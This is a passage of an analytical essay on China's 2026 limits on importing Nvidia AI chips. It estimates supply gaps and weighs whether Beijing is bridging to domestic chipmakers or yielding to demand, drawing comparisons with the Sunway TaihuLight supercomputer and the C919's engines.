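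Beijing wants Chinese chipmakers to have reliable customers, but it could have admitted far more H200s without reducing those chipmakers' sales. By the estimates used earlier, Chinese companies want 2.4 million to 4.2 million H100e a year, and Chinese chipmakers can supply about 1.1 million. That leaves a gap of 1.3 million to 3.1 million, of which 200,000 H200s would fill only 6% to 15%. Protecting this year's sales therefore cannot be the whole reason for limits this strict.

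Beijing may be accepting less computing power now in order to have more later. Suppose it turns away 680,000 H200s in 2026, roughly the difference between the US approvals and its own, and that Chinese output starts at 1.1 million H100e and would otherwise grow by 50% a year. If the refusal raised that growth to 52.5%, the extra Chinese chips would make up for the lost computing power by 2030. An effect that small is plausible if the limits lead CXMT to convert more production lines to HBM, or Huawei's customers to write more software for Ascend. But growth might not change at all, because SMIC and CXMT still could not buy the machines they need to expand faster.

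A company that lacks chips in 2026 may lose users or fall behind on research, and extra chips in 2030 may not undo that, even if the company ends up with the same total number. Executives and analysts told AsiaOne that relying on Chinese chips could slow model development, with no guarantee that those chips would ever narrow the gap with Nvidia.

Chinese companies could rent around a million H100-equivalents abroad, which made the import limits much easier for Beijing to bear. They could train on Nvidia chips in Malaysia without reducing Huawei's share of the mainland market. If the November rule cuts off most of that capacity, the import limits will do more damage to Chinese AI.

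Beijing also has security reasons to reduce its dependence. It has cited a cybersecurity risk from American chips, and Chinese firms have lost access to Nvidia products several times. If the government expects another cutoff, it has good reason to accept slower growth now so that the cutoff does less damage.

### Rationing or giving way

*Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) reported that many analysts in China saw the July policy as a "middle-ground solution" to "temporarily ease the frontier training bottleneck" while Chinese chipmakers developed better products. Shi Shenchang, a Shanghai lawyer who works on export controls, thought Beijing might allow the imports because Chinese chips were unlikely to fill the gap soon.

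IFP argued in October 2025 that China could not keep its ban and still meet its own demand for chips. It therefore expected that the restrictions would probably be short-lived or become narrower, unless Beijing was willing to fall even further behind in AI.

The record so far is mixed. Thirteen months after IFP wrote, Beijing was still holding back large imports of the H200, a much better chip than the ones it had banned, even though the grey-market price of an H200 server had tripled. IFP seems to have underestimated how much shortage Beijing would tolerate. But officials loosened the limits in July, and The Information's sources said soaring demand had helped persuade them.

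The RTX Pro 5500, a graphics card for high-end professional computers, offers better evidence that shortages can lead Beijing to change its policy. In September 2026 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology asked ByteDance, Alibaba and others how many they planned to buy and told some companies that the government intended to approve the purchases, according to *China may let ByteDance, Alibaba buy new Nvidia chips* (2026). A year earlier Beijing had stopped the same companies from buying a similar product, the RTX Pro 6000D. In *China Weighs Allowing Purchases of New Nvidia Chips by ByteDance, Alibaba*, Liu linked the change to companies' struggle to find enough computing power for their chatbots and agents.

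This approval also fits poorly with a strict policy of bridging. The H200 purchases were for training, but the RTX cards suit inference, which Beijing wanted companies to do on Chinese chips. Officials apparently decided there were not enough Chinese chips even for inference.

The concession may be small. Nvidia told partners they might receive only 5% to 10% of the cards they had requested, according to one person cited in BNN Bloomberg's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026). Chinese customers had ordered more than 6 million cards, twice what Nvidia could reportedly make for the whole world in 2027. At that rate, the three largest buyers would receive 150,000 to 300,000 of the 3 million cards they ordered, or at most 90,000 H100e.

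Both readings expect Beijing to import some US chips for now, so one year's imports can't show which is right. If Beijing is only using imports as a bridge until Chinese chips can replace them, it should narrow its approvals as Chinese output rises, first for inference and later for training. If it is instead giving way to demand, it would keep approving more imports as long as demand grew faster than Chinese supply, which could well be the case until 2030 or later.

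The H200s in Hong Kong may provide an earlier sign. Nvidia has stopped shipping, but if the reported 600,000 chips are there and belong to Chinese buyers, Beijing could let them into the mainland. If Nvidia still owns them, the decision is not Beijing's alone. Letting them in after Chinese companies lost capacity abroad would support IFP's view. Leaving them in storage through 2027, while Moonshot and Tencent delayed their models, would show that Beijing was willing to accept serious setbacks to avoid reliance.

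### The Sunway TaihuLight

China has replaced an American processor quickly before. In February 2015 the US Commerce Department put four Chinese supercomputing institutions on its trade blacklist, saying they had used American parts in machines believed to support work on nuclear weapons. Intel could no longer supply the chips for a planned upgrade of Tianhe-2, then the world's fastest supercomputer. Sixteen months later, China unveiled the Sunway TaihuLight, built entirely on a Chinese processor, the SW26010. It was nearly three times as fast as Tianhe-2 on the standard speed test and remained the world's fastest until 2018.

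Chinese engineers had been developing the Sunway line of processors for about a decade before the blacklist, and had built a smaller supercomputer with them in 2011. The blacklist made that programme more valuable, much as the chip controls have done for Huawei's Ascend.

The state also needed very few chips. TaihuLight cost about 1.8 billion yuan and used 40,960 processors, less than 3% of the number of Ascend chips Huawei is expected to make in 2026. For one machine of national importance, a government can accept low yields and a high price per chip, and can pay scientists to rewrite their programs.

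The new processor had slow memory, a weakness it shared with Ascend chips. In 2016 the American computer scientist Jack Dongarra compared TaihuLight with the older Tianhe-2 on a second test, which moves a lot of data for each calculation, as many scientific programs do. TaihuLight, with its Chinese chips, managed only 0.37 petaflops, compared with 0.58 for Tianhe-2.

Tianhe-2's own upgrade took until about 2018. Its engineers replaced Intel's accelerators, which did most of the arithmetic, with a Chinese design but kept Intel's main processors. State effort ended the reliance of a few flagship machines on Intel within a few years, but the wider market kept buying from the company. Intel still earned 29% of its revenue from China in 2024, although that figure includes chips in computers that Chinese factories export.

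### The C919's engines

The C919 is a passenger jet about the size of a Boeing 737, made by state-owned COMAC. In 2009 COMAC chose the LEAP-1C engine from CFM International, a joint venture between America's GE and France's Safran. The C919 entered service in 2023 and still used that engine in 2026. The state-owned engine maker AECC has been developing a replacement, the CJ-1000A, for more than a decade. It ran the first one on the ground in 2018 and later flew it on a test aircraft.

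A Chinese engine for the C919 would have had hundreds of guaranteed sales, because China's three largest airlines, all state-owned, ordered about 100 of the planes each in 2023 and 2024. But the engine is hard to make. The turbine blades in a modern engine work in gas hotter than the melting point of their metal, so manufacturers grow each blade as a single crystal and run cooling air through fine channels inside it. AECC then has to show regulators that the whole engine is safe over thousands of hours of running, and more money can shorten that testing only so much.

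The US tested this reliance in 2025 by suspending licences for engine sales to COMAC at the end of May. It restored them in early July as part of a deal with China over rare earths. There was no other engine to switch to, but the suspension was too short to show how COMAC would have coped. China's ability to withhold rare earths probably did more to restore supply than any progress on its own engine, the CJ-1000A.

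COMAC has relied on CFM engines as a stopgap for 17 years. Because it always intended to switch to a Chinese engine, this is not lock-in as defined here, but the reliance has lasted long enough to give Washington real influence. Chinese companies may likewise drop Nvidia once Huawei's chips are ready, but that could also take many years.

### What differs for AI chips

| | TaihuLight's processors | C919 engines | AI chips |
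| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quantity needed | 40,960, once | Two for each aircraft, plus spares | Millions a year |
| Use for a worse product | Yes, with rewritten programs | Very little | Yes for inference, less for large training runs |
| Protected market | A few state laboratories | State-owned airlines | State data centres, plus any private demand Beijing closes to imports |
| Access to foreign tools | Few controls on ordinary chipmaking machines | Western controls on key engine technology | Controls on machines, foundries and HBM |
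| Outcome | Replacement within 16 months of the US block | Imports continue after 17 years | Partial replacement so far |

As with the supercomputer's processors, a company can make up for weak AI chips by using more of them, and can replace any that fail. COMAC can't make up for weak engines by adding more to an aircraft designed for two. Chinese chipmakers can therefore start earning money from their AI chips, and finding the chips' faults, long before the chips are as good as Nvidia's, while an engine maker earns almost nothing until its engine is nearly as good as its rivals'.

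AI chips are closer to jet engines than to TaihuLight's processors, though, in how hard they are to produce. TaihuLight's designers needed one batch of processors, at a time when China could buy the machines to make ordinary chips. Huawei needs millions of dies and stacks of HBM every year, and the United States and its allies restrict the equipment used to make both. Beijing can guarantee Huawei customers, as it did for the C919, but that would not get China an extreme-ultraviolet machine or enable CXMT to stack memory reliably.

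The protected market for AI chips is also much larger than TaihuLight's was. The planned computing network would cost about $60 billion a year, more than 200 times TaihuLight's total cost. That gives Chinese chipmakers far more chances to learn from production and use. But while a state laboratory could wait for a program to run well on TaihuLight's SW26010 chip, much of the most demanding AI work is at private companies such as ByteDance and Moonshot, which lose users if their models fall behind.

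Beijing refused most of the H20 and then H200 chips that the United States was willing to sell, before Chinese chipmakers could replace them. It had not turned away available American products in either earlier case. The United States cut off the Intel chips, and COMAC kept buying engines whenever it could. So if Chinese AI chips take as long to develop as the CJ-1000A engine, China could face years of shortage instead of years of dependence on Nvidia.
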